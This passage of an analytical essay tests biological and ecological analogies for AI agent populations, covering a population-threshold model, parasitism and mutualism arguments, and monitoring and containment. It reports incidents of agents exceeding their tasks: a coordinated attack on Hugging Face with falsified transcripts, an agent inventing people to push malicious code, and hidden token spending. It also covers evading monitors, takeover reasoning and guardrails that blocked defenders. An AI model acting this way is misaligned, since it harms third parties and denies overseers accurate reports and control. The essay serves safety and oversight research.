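Growth is slow just above the threshold. With these values, 1,000 agents would take about 23 intervals to become 2,000. That is less than a day if each attempt takes an hour, but nearly two years if each takes a month. Crawley and Tanaka do not estimate how long an attempt takes.

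The threshold is very sensitive to the other values. Each row of the next table changes one value and keeps the rest fixed.

| Change | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | About 463 |
| β rises from 0.035 to 0.07 | About 86 |
| p_crit rises from 0.20 to 0.40 | About 1.7 million |
| p_ref rises from 0.10 to 0.15 | About 90 |

With a β of 0.07, the agents cooperate better, and each doubling removes about 4.7 percent of the remaining failures. The population then has to be only 5.4 times as large as the tested group, compared with 28.9 times before. A developer could raise β without making any single agent more capable, for example by training agents to share their findings clearly.

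A p_crit of 0.40 means that losses are twice as high relative to gains, for example because defenders shut down agents twice as fast or because each success provides room for only half as many new ones. The population then has to raise its success rate from 10 to 40 percent. This would take about 1.7 million agents, because each doubling of the population raises the rate so little. If these values were realistic, shutting agents down faster would be a very effective defence.

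A higher p_ref means the tested group was more capable to begin with, so a threshold that a laboratory estimated for one model would not apply to the next.

The same sensitivity makes the threshold hard to estimate. Suppose the laboratory ran its test on the 16 agents 100 times and counted 10 successes. The standard error would be 3 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 7 or 13 percent. Even if the laboratory knew everything else exactly, the threshold would be about 1,180 agents at 7 percent and about 176 at 13 percent.

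### Luck near the threshold

The equation gives the population's expected size, but each joint attempt either succeeds or fails. If 300 agents make an attempt when κ is 1 and μ is 0.2, they have about a 19 percent chance of success. A success would add 300 agents and 60 would be lost, leaving 540, which is above the threshold. One lucky attempt could therefore take a population over the threshold even when its expected size is shrinking.

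A population can also shrink through bad luck. If it starts with 1,000 agents, it has about a 39 percent chance of failing four times in a row, which would reduce it to about 410. To stay safely below the threshold, a laboratory would have to leave a wide margin.

If the threshold is real, defenders would not have to find every agent, because a population they had pushed well below it would tend to shrink on its own. Boudry's comparison with antibiotics suggests that they would have to, but the comparison applies only if some agents are harder to remove than others. Crawley and Tanaka's model leaves this possibility out because it holds the mix of agents fixed.

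### Unlimited resources

The model treats κ as a constant, so the agents never run short of computers to use or other agents to recruit. Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge this and suggest letting κ vary with N where supplies are scarce. A limited supply would cap growth, as carrying capacity does in the Lotka-Volterra model, but there could still be a threshold below that cap.

A more important assumption is that a success adds agents in proportion to the number already there. This makes sense if every agent can use one discovery to add others. But if a success made room for only 50 new agents, however many took part, a large population would shrink even if every attempt succeeded. With μ at 0.2, a population of more than 250 loses over 50 agents per interval. The takeoff depends on this assumption at least as much as on cooperation.

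Crawley and Tanaka cite the Hugging Face incident as an example of how agents that are already running can be recruited, so by their definition we could treat the message board as a growing population. It went from one agent to 53 in the first three hours and to 76 in the next three. Growth per member fell sharply, whereas in the model it rises with population size. Many more agents joined on 10 and 11 July, after OpenAI had launched new batches. The board's size seems to have depended largely on how many agents OpenAI was running.

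### Constant losses

The model also assumes that each agent faces the same risk of removal regardless of population size, but a large group could be easier to notice. The outage of 4 July led OpenAI to begin a security investigation the next day. On 6 July it replaced the affected service, and the replacement erased an earlier message board. With κ at 1, a population of 10,000 in the worked example would stop growing if its losses rose from 20 percent to just over 28 percent.

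Losses can also happen all at once. When many of the runs ended together on 12 July, the attack lost all its main coordinators. Averaging this loss into a constant μ would hide the most important fact about it, that one event removed a large part of the group.

But a large population might also be better at avoiding removal. Some of the agents worked on ways to get around automated security checks, and new agents rebuilt a message board about two days after OpenAI erased the old one. OpenAI had restarted the tests in between, so the agents did not survive removal by their own efforts.

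### Sharing the work

The example assumes that 1,000 agents do 1,000 times as much useful work as one. Crawley and Tanaka work out what happens if they do not:

- If useful work grows more slowly than the population, in proportion to N^0.72, the threshold in the example rises from 463 to about 1,714.
- If useful work levels off because of a bottleneck, the threshold is about 550. But with a β below about 0.026, no population of any size would grow.
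- If extra agents eventually get in each other's way, the population grows only between about 761 and 2,610 agents.

The agents on the message board had all of these problems to some degree. They developed words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with each other, but these did not always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal and then went ahead. One of the main organisers complained about duplicated effort. Even so, METR believes the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability could not have, but says more experiments would be needed to know how much the coordination helped.

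Controlled tests also suggest that sharing is imperfect. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested agents that could help each other without losing anything themselves. Doubling the number of agents running on OpenAI's o3-mini from 10 to 20 raised the number of completed tasks by only 82 percent. If useful work in the worked example grew at that rate, the threshold would be about 790. Other models did much worse. GPT-5-mini's efficiency fell from 95.1 to 30.3 percent.

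*Agensh* (2026) tested much larger groups. It gave teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents six hours to work on demanding software tasks and measured the share of tests that the finished software passed. On average across five tasks, this share rose from 19.3 percent with one agent to 28.8 percent with 128. On one task, involving the document converter pandoc, it rose from 33.9 percent with one agent to 50.9 percent with 128 and 55.1 percent with 1,024.

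Putting these results into the formula gives a β of about 0.026 for the five tasks together and about 0.056 for pandoc. The threshold in the worked example would be about 1,560 agents with the first value and about 130 with the second. For pandoc, β fell from about 0.061 up to 128 agents to about 0.042 between 128 and 1,024, so an estimate based on the smaller teams would have overestimated how well the largest team would do. These figures are only a rough guide, because passing more of a program's tests is different from succeeding more often at a whole attempt.

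The formula could also understate how much adding agents helps. If three teams of 16 agents try independently, each with a 10 percent chance, there is a 27 percent chance that at least one succeeds. If one team's success lets everyone in, 48 agents would already be above the threshold. A β of 0.035 implies that additional agents mostly fail at the same things as the first ones. This assumption is plausible for copies of one model, and it accounts for the difference between 48 and 463 agents.

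### No data on real growth

Nobody has measured how the chance of adding new agents changes with the size of a group. Crawley and Tanaka use the closest public figures they found, OpenAI's results for 1, 4 and 16 agents. Their estimates of β range from 0.025 to 0.069 on a test of exploiting software flaws, and from 0.113 to 0.328 on a test of finding information online. Each estimate uses three data points, and OpenAI did not publish the number of trials. Crawley and Tanaka therefore say only that the results are consistent with their formula, and that many other curves would fit as well.

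The Hugging Face incident does not fill this gap. The agents worked together to get information, and there is no sign in METR's account that they were trying to start more agents. On 11 July, after one agent had confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, the share of agents on the board that had joined the attack jumped from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent. The jump resembles a threshold, but the agent's discovery set it off, and there is no evidence that it depended on the group reaching a particular size.

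Large groups may make such discoveries more likely, which is the effect that p(N) describes. Researchers would have to repeat the test many times with groups of different sizes to find out, because a single incident provides only one group size and one outcome.

### Testing larger populations step by step

Crawley and Tanaka propose ecological red teaming and population pacing. Developers already do red teaming, which means attacking or provoking their own systems to find dangerous behaviour. In ecological red teaming, they would also study whether a population of agents could grow, by measuring how p(N) changes with the population's size and estimating κ and μ. Population pacing means increasing the number of agents gradually, re-estimating the threshold for every new generation of models, and keeping deployments below it.

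They point out that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a famous mathematics problem, while its published results on security-related tasks cover groups of at most 16. The tasks are different, but a test of 16 agents is a poor basis for judging a population more than 600 times as large. This argument doesn't depend on the formula's details, since it holds whenever ability improves with the number of agents in a way that nobody has measured.

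Population pacing would be hard to apply because a developer does not fully control how many agents cooperate. OpenAI had planned for agents working alone, but about 1,200 of them worked as a group. A safe limit would have to cover all agents that could find a way to communicate, including those on unrelated tasks.

The tests themselves could also be dangerous. The attack on Hugging Face began in an evaluation that OpenAI had tried to isolate, and the proposal calls for much larger groups of agents to attempt something worse. Researchers could reduce the risk by working entirely in simulation, where adding an agent would increase a number in their records without running a new agent. But agents might behave differently if they noticed the simulation.

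A laboratory could check the formula by giving groups of agents of different sizes the same tasks and the same resources per agent. If 16 agents succeed 10 percent of the time and β is 0.035, then 64 agents should succeed about 14.3 percent of the time, 256 agents 18.3 percent, and 1,024 agents 22.2 percent. If the success rate levelled off at 15 percent, a population that needed 20 percent to replace its losses would never grow.

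This would be expensive, because the laboratory would need about 660 trials at each size to tell 14.3 percent from 18.3 percent with reasonable confidence. The trials with 256 agents would require roughly 170,000 agent runs. Scoring partial progress would give more information per trial, but, as with the pandoc results, partial progress may not lead to success.

Even an accurate curve for p(N) would not establish the threshold, because κ and μ might also change with size. To test for a threshold, researchers would have to start simulated populations at several sizes, record both gains and losses, and include comparison groups whose members could not communicate. Crawley and Tanaka would be right if small populations shrank, large ones grew, and the difference disappeared without communication. They would be wrong about those agents if growth per member stayed the same or fell as the groups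 got larger. If large groups also grew when their members could not communicate, something other than cooperation would have to explain the growth.

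## Where the biological comparisons hold and where they fail

A comparison with biology is worth making when it helps us predict something we couldn't predict from the agent's objective alone. By that standard, most of the cases don't need a biological comparison.

| Case | Host | What the host loses | Who gains | What spreads by copying | Did biology predict anything extra? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
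| Broken vase | None, though the household loses | A vase | Nobody | Nothing | No |
| ROME's mining | The training team | Processor time | Unknown | Possibly the habit of mining, through training | No |
| Test tokens | An account holder | Tokens | OpenAI | Nothing | No |
| Police tip | The police | Possibly detectives' time | Nobody | Nothing | No |
| UN portal | Other users, if the server ran short | Server capacity | Whoever wanted the data | Nothing | No |
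| Gym booking | Another customer | A reservation | The agent's user | Nothing | No |
| Tierra | Longer programs | Room for their offspring | Shorter programs | Programs, with errors | Yes, cycles in numbers and greater diversity |
| Spiral personas | Users | Time, and sometimes their health | The pattern, if it is a replicator | Seeds and other posts | Yes, but the predictions have done badly or remain untested |
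| Hugging Face attack | Hugging Face | Control of private data | The agents, in information | Nothing, since OpenAI started every agent | Not about the attack, and the population threshold is untested |

Biological comparisons produced predictions of their own only where something spreads by copying. Tierra is the clearest success, but its programs had no objective, so the biological explanation had no rival. The programs also reproduced with errors and competed for memory, so "evolution" describes what they did almost literally. Ray's parasites preserved diversity in Tierra. Similarly, *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) notes that parasites in living communities can reduce competition and increase biodiversity.

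The behaviour of digital parasites also depends on the rules of their world. In Avida, another platform for digital evolution, parasitism often means taking processor time from other programs. *Tapes Together Strong* (2026) describes a world where theft wastes energy. A thief that takes 10 units might receive only 6, and the other 4 are lost from a supply that both programs need to run. Theft can therefore slow the thief's own copying, which limits further theft. An AI agent that spends a stranger's tokens is not limited in this way.

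In the gym case, we could predict from ecology that interference would occur when places run short, but we could also predict it from the agent's objective. Biologists' questions were more useful here than their theories. For instance, asking who gained from ROME's mining shows how little anyone knows about it.

### Gradient descent is not reproduction

Companies shape language models mainly by gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) in many small steps that reduce an error or raise a reward. A commenter replying to Douglas argues that evolution therefore plays almost no part. A human baby carries dozens of new mutations, some of which may affect how many children it later has, whereas copying a model to another computer reproduces its weights exactly. On this view, everything a chatbot does is a by-product of training, and no variant becomes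 more common by leaving more offspring.

One reply is that gradient descent is a kind of selection. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) treats the random weights at the start of training as the initial variation, and training as amplifying the useful patterns in it. But the paper also says that nothing in training renews this variation, so the cycle doesn't repeat as it does in evolution.

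*Direct From Darwin* (2026) draws a closer mathematical link through the Price equation, a general formula for evolutionary change. When offspring resemble their parents exactly, it says:

change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) ÷ (the average of w)

Here z is an individual's trait and w is the number of copies the individual leaves. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies.

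Suppose half of the seeds in circulation ask readers to share them. Each of these leaves three copies, each of the rest leaves one, and the copies replace the originals. The average number of copies is 2 and the covariance is 0.5. Dividing the covariance by the average gives 0.25, so the share of seeds that ask for sharing rises from 50 to 75 percent. But we had to know how many copies each kind of seed leaves before we could calculate this. *Direct From Darwin* itself calls the equation tautological. We would learn nothing about which traits will spread by showing that AI development obeys it.

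A better reply is that selection needs variation from some source, not copying errors in particular, and developers produce plenty of variation on purpose. The biological comparison is weaker on inheritance. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) observes that an advanced AI might design descendants that have little in common with it, whereas a puppy resembles its parents. If descendants differ that much, the success of one generation is weak evidence about the next. The paper also predicts that people will decide, at least initially, which systems get computing power. This is close to the domestication reply to Hendrycks.

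Douglas answers that cultural selection lies between blind evolution and careful design. People who eat bitter cassava, for example, learned to soak and dry it in ways that remove cyanide long before anyone knew about cyanide. They made changes on purpose, but kept the ones that worked without understanding why. Douglas expects something similar with chatbot characters. He thinks one AI reasoning about how to spread would explore only a small part of what many half-random variations could reach, though he is very unsure of this. He also thinks selection matters most when defenders screen for bad intentions, because characters with sincerely good intentions would pass.

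This answer works for seeds and manifestos, which people copy, edit and abandon. It does not show that the models are parasites, because their weights change only when someone trains them. The gradient-descent objection is therefore a strong reason not to call ROME an evolved parasite, but a much weaker reason not to call a text one.

### Parasites by evolution and parasites by choice

The same commenter distinguishes evolutionary from economic parasitism. A tapeworm feeds off its host because its ancestors left more offspring that way, and it cannot change how it lives even if this stops benefiting it. An economic parasite takes from others as a tactic. A capable agent could adopt that tactic when it served the agent's goals and switch to trade or cooperation when it no longer did.

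| | Evolutionary parasite | Economic parasite |
|---|---|---|
| Why it exploits its host | Its ancestors spread that way | It expects to get closer to its goals |
| If exploitation stops paying | It carries on, and rivals displace it over generations | It stops once it notices |
| In an unfamiliar situation | It does what it inherited, useful or not | It uses whatever tactic looks best |
| What its stated intentions reveal | Little | A lot, if they are sincere |
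| How to stop it | Interrupt the copying | Change its goals or what pays |

Flexible behaviour alone doesn't show that a parasite is economic. The virus lambda can lie dormant inside a bacterium for many generations, then burst out when something damages the bacterium's DNA. But that switch evolved in response to a danger that the virus's ancestors met many times. An economic parasite could also respond sensibly to a situation that nobody had met before.

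To tell an economic parasite from an evolved one, a researcher could let an agent finish its task sooner by taking processor time from a neighbouring program, then change the rules partway through so that taking it slows the agent down. An economic parasite should stop within the same session. If the agent carried on, that would not prove evolution, because training can leave a model with a habit that it never copies to anything. The researcher would also have to show that the habit had spread because versions with it left more copies than versions without it.

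The wallet incident and the attack on Hugging Face look economic, since the agents took things they expected to help with their tasks. The commenter also expects truly capable agents to do what they judge best, so that a good moral case for treating people well might change their behaviour. METR's test of o3 gives a reason to doubt this, because the model used a trick that it recognised was contrary to the user's intention.

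### The differences Douglas lists

Douglas gives four ways in which chatbot characters differ from living parasites.

The texts that carry these characters can recombine freely. A user can paste half of one seed into another, so a strain may not stay distinct long enough to adapt to one route of spread. Douglas guesses that this will matter less than it seems, partly because a strong sense of identity appears to help a character spread, and a mixture might lose it. Bacteria also swap genes, sometimes between species, and biologists can still track resistant strains, so recombination makes the comparison harder to apply but doesn't rule it out.

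Chatbots can also reason. A character could try several messages and keep the one that works, which a tapeworm cannot do. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models how much this kind of search speeds up adaptation. In each generation, one of two actions, A or B, succeeds, and individuals that chose the other leave no offspring. If A succeeds 80 percent of the time, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when 80 percent of its members choose A. A lineage in which everyone chose A would die out the first time B succeeded.

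Natural selection can take arbitrarily long to reach the best mix if few individuals start with it. Populations that learn and pass on what they learn reach it sooner. Those that also generate and test variants of themselves reach it even sooner if they learn effectively enough.

But how well search works depends on the test that guides it. Suppose the test wrongly indicates that each action succeeds half the time. More search then brings the lineage more quickly to an even split, where its expected log growth per generation is about 0.19 lower than with the best mix. After ten generations it would typically be about a seventh as large as a lineage with the best mix. A reasoning parasite could likewise adapt quickly to a misleading test, for example by writing messages that another chatbot rates as persuasive but people ignore.

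Douglas calls the third difference substrate instability. Companies replace chatbot models within months, while a living parasite may have thousands of generations to adapt to its host. Such rapid replacement could favour patterns that work on almost any model, or it could wipe out many patterns.

The last difference, which may be the most important of the four, is human control. The companies that a pattern depends on can also remove what it needs. OpenAI, for example, can retrain a model, limit its memory or filter posts out of its training data, whereas no host species can redesign its own body like that.

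Douglas presents all of these as reasons his predictions might fail even if the comparison is basically right. That makes the comparison harder to refute, because a defender could blame blurred strains on recombination and a sudden disappearance on a model being retired. It helps that he said in advance what would count against his view, and some later evidence does count against it.

### Words that suggest a will to live

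Axios' *The bot population bomb* (2026) compares the growth in AI agents to the Cambrian era, when simple life diversified into a vast number of species. The article attributes this growth, though, to developers and start-ups deploying agents. "Population explosion" may describe the numbers fairly, but it can suggest to readers that the agents are trying to multiply.

Coverage of the attack on Hugging Face used similar language. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* criticises headlines about "rogue AI" and one commentator's phrase "three consecutive secret AI civilizations". The problem extends to academic research. Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026) summarises a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, which found bold claims that often lacked support.

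None of the incidents in the table shows a survival drive. Some of the Hugging Face agents did nearly the opposite, ending their own runs early so that others could learn about the scorer. The simulated agents that attacked each other when energy ran low come closest to showing one, but the researchers had given them the option to attack.

Natural selection doesn't require a drive to survive. A flu virus, for example, spreads without wanting anything. Lo and Zhao argue in a companion paper, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), that AI systems whose behaviour leads to more copies can likewise become more common without intending to reproduce. Crawley and Tanaka also define their population without reference to wants. Readers are mistaken when they infer a motive from growth.

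### The argument from peaceful equilibria

In an essay for the Effective Altruism Forum, Kiel Brennan-Marquez draws a more hopeful view from ecology. He argues that powerful agents with conflicting goals usually settle into mutualism, avoidance or indifference, so even a very capable AI whose goals differed from ours would be unlikely to subjugate people or wipe them out.

Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young. The leading explanation is that the wolves keep other predators away and the monkeys help the wolves find rodents. People and jellyfish can hurt each other, but people generally find it easier to swim somewhere else than to fight, and most people never think about plankton.

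Brennan-Marquez sees no reason why greater ability would change the odds that an AI destroys people. An AI that could do so more easily, Brennan-Marquez argues, could also avoid people or cooperate with them more easily.

But the outcome depends on how much the effort for each option falls. Suppose avoiding a rival takes 200 units of effort in total and eliminating it takes 1,000. If growing ability cuts these to 100 and 50, elimination becomes the easier choice even though both amounts fell. Not knowing how they will change is no reason to expect avoidance to remain easier. *But why would the AI kill us?* claims that removing people would be much easier than monitoring them closely enough to stop them from building a rival superintelligence. That is also a guess, but it describes one way the two amounts could diverge.

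Nature also looks more peaceful than it has been, because the relationships we can observe today leave out the species that died out. The moa, giant flightless birds in New Zealand, went extinct within about two centuries of people's arrival. They had evolved without human hunters and had no time to adapt to them. Many peaceful relationships in nature developed over a great many generations, as each side adapted to the other. If one side's abilities grow within a few years, the other may never catch up.

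A count of all relationships between species is also mostly pairs that hardly meet, such as people and deep-sea fish. People and AI systems use the same electricity, land and computers, so they are more like two species sharing a small valley.

Indifference can do a lot of damage. Brennan-Marquez accepts this, and mentions the rainforest species that people have harmed without paying them any attention. Most of the harm in the table also came from agents pursuing something else.

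Mutualism offers more protection, but only under certain conditions. In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler supposed that machines would treat us kindly because they would depend on us. Lo and Zhao test this idea with a model of competing AI lineages, groups of systems that share weights and equipment. Some copies in a lineage help people, which leaves them fewer resources for multiplying, while the others use all their resources to multiply.

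If the help only makes people better off, rival lineages share the benefits without helping, so selection doesn't favour helping. But a failure can hit every copy in a lineage at once, and people may then restore the copies that helped them, so helpful copies give the lineage a way to recover.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, each unhelpful copy becomes 2 copies and each helpful one becomes 1.5 in nine periods out of ten. In the tenth period, a failure occurs, and people then restore every helpful copy but only 10 percent of the unhelpful ones.

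| Helpful share of the lineage | Normal period | Failure | Average growth per period | The same, if half of the unhelpful copies come back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | × 2 | × 0.1 | 48 percent | 74 percent |
| 30 percent | × 1.85 | × 0.37 | 57 percent | 67 percent |
| 100 percent | × 1.5 | × 1 | 44 percent | 44 percent |

The best share of helpful copies is 30 percent at first, but it drops to zero once more than about 31 percent of the unhelpful copies come back after a failure. They might come back because people restore the wrong copies or because the copies can restore themselves.

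Lo and Zhao find thresholds of both kinds. They also find that a growing AI population can remove the incentive without any improvement in technology, because people's limited help has to cover more copies. People may also stop checking whom they restore, since the person who checks does the work and everyone shares the benefit. Even if some helpful behaviour persists, there may be too little of it for people to survive alongside the AI systems.

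On this model, Butler's hope lasts only while AI systems need us, and their growing ability would end that need. The model assumes that lineages inherit their share of helpful copies and that selection acts on that share, so the gradient-descent objection applies here too. It describes conditions for mutualism but doesn't show that AI systems are on either path.

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) also treats mutualism as conditional, in this case on governance. In the paper's simulations, governed mutualism did well, while too little or too much governance could lead to domination, weak benefits for both sides or restricted development. The equations behind these results already include penalties for conflict and a stabilising term for governance, so the simulations show what the theory implies better than they test it.

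More capable AI agents don't necessarily share peacefully either. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) reports that more intelligent agents can do worse as a group when they repeatedly decide whether to try for a shared resource without knowing its capacity or how many rivals they have.

### A test for any comparison

Anyone who compares an AI system to an organism should be able to name the parties, the resource, the copying process and a prediction that could fail. The claim that ROME was a parasite does not meet this standard, because nobody has established who gained or whether the mining became more common.

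Some comparisons, such as the one between server users and competing species, involve no copying. They can still be sound, but they can't support conclusions that depend on reproduction.

Crawley and Tanaka's model passes because it defines its parties, resource and copying process, and because its claim that a threshold exists could turn out to be wrong. They say the model does not establish whether any current population is near that threshold. Geist and colleagues' proposed risk indicators would pass if someone showed that the indicators predict incidents better than a simple count of agents does.

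For spiral personas, a claim that passes might be that seeds containing a request to share them will make up a larger proportion of the seeds posted on Reddit each month. A researcher could collect the posts and find that the proportion stays flat.

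## Containment and monitoring when no agent means harm

Nearly all the agents in these cases did damage while trying to do something else, so safeguards designed to detect an intent to hurt people will miss much of this damage. An impact penalty gives an agent a reason to leave things alone, whereas containment limits what the agent can reach or use. Monitoring means observing an agent's actions, reasoning or resource use so that people can step in.

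Prevention is easier in one respect when an agent means no harm. Giving the agent test tokens, or a way to ask for them, would probably have prevented the wallet incident, but neither would have stopped a model that was trying to make the wallet's owner lose money.

### Watching effects as well as reasoning

If Anthropic had monitored Claude Haiku 4.5's reasoning for hostile plans, it would probably have missed the false police tip, because the model seems to have been filling in a form with example content. A monitor that listed every form the model sent to an outside organisation would have included the tip that night, though someone would still have had to read the list.

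Safeguards that judge intent can also block people who mean well. After the July attack, Hugging Face tried to use leading AI models to investigate. Liming Zhu, a research director at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, writes that the models' safety guardrails blocked the requests because they could not tell defenders from attackers.

Reading an agent's reasoning is still useful if the monitor looks for signs that the agent is exceeding its task. Some of the Hugging Face agents wrote that the attack was out of scope. A monitor looking for such admissions could have raised an alarm, even though it would have found little evidence of a wish to do harm.

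In July 2026, the security team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, noticed data leaving a test machine through a network that hides where traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents working on a cybersecurity exercise had started targeting real people and organisations. One had tried to put malicious code into a public software project, and had invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but AISI thinks it did so to complete the exercise.

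The activity began on 25 July, but the alert came only on 28 July, and AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of it. The alert came from general network security because AISI was not monitoring the exercise in real time. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that the institute added real-time monitoring and tighter internet controls before resuming most of its tests around the start of October.

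No single signal would have covered all the cases.

| What to watch | Where it could help | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | The Hugging Face attack, which some agents called out of scope | The police tip, where the model seems to have seen nothing wrong |
| Outgoing connections | AISI's exercise, and ROME's mining, which set off firewall alerts | A harmful message to a website the agent may use |
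| Computing use | ROME's diverted processors | Anything small, such as one cancelled booking |
| Requests to outside services | The UN data portal | A single request that does a lot of damage |

A limit on the number of requests would not have been enough even for the UN portal, where the agents averaged only about one request every six minutes. Counting how often they kept trying after the site refused them would have been more informative.

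People also need records that the agent cannot edit. The model that spent the stranger's tokens left the tokens' source out of its report, and some of the Hugging Face agents falsified entries in their own transcripts. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya et al., 2026) therefore takes its evidence from the software around the agent, which logs every action the agent takes through it. The company supplying the agent promises to keep certain rules, such as emailing only people on a list, and deposits money as a guarantee. If a user complains, an independent verifier runs a program that checks the log against the rules.

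Across three sets of tests, this check found a violation in 63.6 percent of the runs that contained one. It missed many of the others because important facts, such as what the user had permitted, appeared only in ordinary conversation. When Hua and colleagues changed the software to record these facts in a fixed format, the figure rose to 79.8 percent. The false positive rate was about 7 percent with or without this change.

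This method works only for rules that a program can check. A program can detect whether an agent has paid a particular account, but not whether it has paid somebody the user dislikes. It could detect that Haiku 4.5 had submitted a police form, but it would be hard for it to detect that the contents were false.

### Lists of forbidden acts and lists of permitted ones

Zhu's account of the gym booking shows what a list of forbidden acts can miss. The user asked the agent to move him up the waiting list, but did not tell it to cancel anyone's reservation. The gym's software displayed booking limits but did not enforce them. As with the police form, somebody would have had to foresee the act to forbid it specifically. A ban on all cancellations would also have stopped the agent from cancelling the user's own classes.

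A list of permitted acts could let the agent read the timetable, book a free place, join a waiting list and cancel the user's own bookings. This list would have protected the other customer even if nobody had imagined what the agent might do. But it would also block any harmless act missing from it. If the gym started asking customers to confirm their attendance, the agent would have to stop and ask for permission, and the user might lose the place in the meantime.

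An agent can act within its permissions and still do something its user didn't want. Mint reports that Muse, an agent made by Meta, accepted a $600 offer for the tech reviewer Matt Robb's keyboard and gave the buyer his pickup address. Robb had chosen "Always" for the agent's permissions, but thought it would still ask him before accepting an offer. Meta said Muse had not breached its privacy controls, and promised to make the prompt clearer. The setting permitted a general type of action, but whether Robb wanted to accept an offer depended on the buyer and the price.

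He could have set a minimum price and asked to approve every buyer before Muse shared his address. But each condition takes effort to write and brings more interruptions, and someone tired of approving messages may choose "Always" to stop the questions.

Zhu suggests a check between the two kinds of list: a person or another AI system inspects the agent's plan before it acts. A reviewer would struggle to foresee that an agent will cancel a stranger's booking, but can easily object after seeing the cancellation in the plan. The check fails if the plan omits the cancellation, or if the agent chooses it only after the plan is approved.

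Restricting AI models to a few permitted connections can still leave security gaps, because the services they connect to may be vulnerable. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI cut connections its models might use to reach the internet during training and testing, but kept some for measurements, logging and identity checks. It then had AI agents look for weaknesses in these services, and they found vulnerabilities in almost all of them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. When OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models in October 2026, it gave them no internet access.

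*OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* explains that the models now practise on a large stored collection of web pages. Stored pages would have suited Haiku 4.5's exercise well, because a false tip entered on a copy of a police form reaches nobody. But agents in ordinary use still need the live web, because a stored copy of a gym's website can't book a class.

Physically disconnecting whole data centres would be more expensive. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said research teams would have to work at data centres around the world and doubted the extra security would justify the cost.

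A list of forbidden actions is probably enough where people can easily undo mistakes, such as in a folder with a recent backup. A list of permitted actions is more likely to be worthwhile when an agent can spend money or contact strangers.

### What the incident counts measure

AISI ran its exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs (8.2 percent), an agent acted against real people or organisations. The results differed greatly between models.

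| Model | Runs | Runs with such acts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21 percent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3 percent |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These figures don't measure how often AI agents fail in general. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or acting against them online. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the exercise appear unsolvable unless the agent went beyond its task. But some agents went beyond their task even when they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt is only part of the explanation.

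The 10 runs are also not independent pieces of evidence, because one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the activity came from one agent.

Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests and found three in which a model had broken into a real organisation. That is about one run in 47,000, so AISI's rate was almost 4,000 times as high. Differences between the models can't explain most of this gap, since Mythos 5 was involved in both sets of incidents. Anthropic's tests were supposed to be sealed off from the internet, and a model in a test that really is sealed off cannot break into an outside organisation, however it behaves.

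In May 2026, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by faking results or covering their tracks. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* notes that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to internal models and information. The count shows that the problem is not confined to one developer, but there is no total number of tasks from which to calculate a rate. Forty-four incidents would be one in a thousand if the agents had run 44,000 tasks, or one in a million if they had run 44 million.

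Incident counts also vary by source. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga finds roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised acts that four AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026, but puts the likely total at over 80. Eurasia Review's opinion piece *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* proposes a standard record of each incident, covering the original task, the limit the agent crossed, the evidence, the response and any harm. This would make incidents easier to compare, but calculating rates would also require companies to publish how many runs went well.

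### A small rate at a large scale

Scale also makes monitoring harder. If one task in 10,000 has a fault and agents carry out a million tasks a day, a monitor has to find 100 faults among 999,900 ordinary tasks each day. Applying Hua and colleagues' detection rates to all million tasks shows how difficult this is.

| Check | Faults caught each day | False alarms each day | Share of alarms that are real |
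|---|---|---|---|
| With the original records | 64 | About 67,000 | About 1 in 1,050 |
| With better records | 80 | About 74,000 | About 1 in 930 |
| One narrow rule (invented rates) | 30 | 10 | 3 in 4 |

If each alarm took a minute to check, 67,000 alarms would occupy about 140 people for an eight-hour day. The narrow rule catches fewer faults, but two people could quickly check all its alarms. Such a rule might raise an alarm only when an agent uses an anonymising network its task does not need. Several narrow rules that each catch different faults would be more useful than one broad rule whose alarms nobody has time to check.

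Hua and colleagues avoid most of these false alarms because their check runs only when a user complains. But only someone involved in the session can trigger the check, so the owner of the borrowed wallet and the Philadelphia police would have had no way to do so.

### The American practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, the US standards body NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The agencies use the US administration's term "super intelligence", or SI, for AI.

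National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* defines an "SI control incident" as one or more agents taking "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the explicit or implicit limits an operator has set to define the task or keep people in control. A near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident but did not become one.

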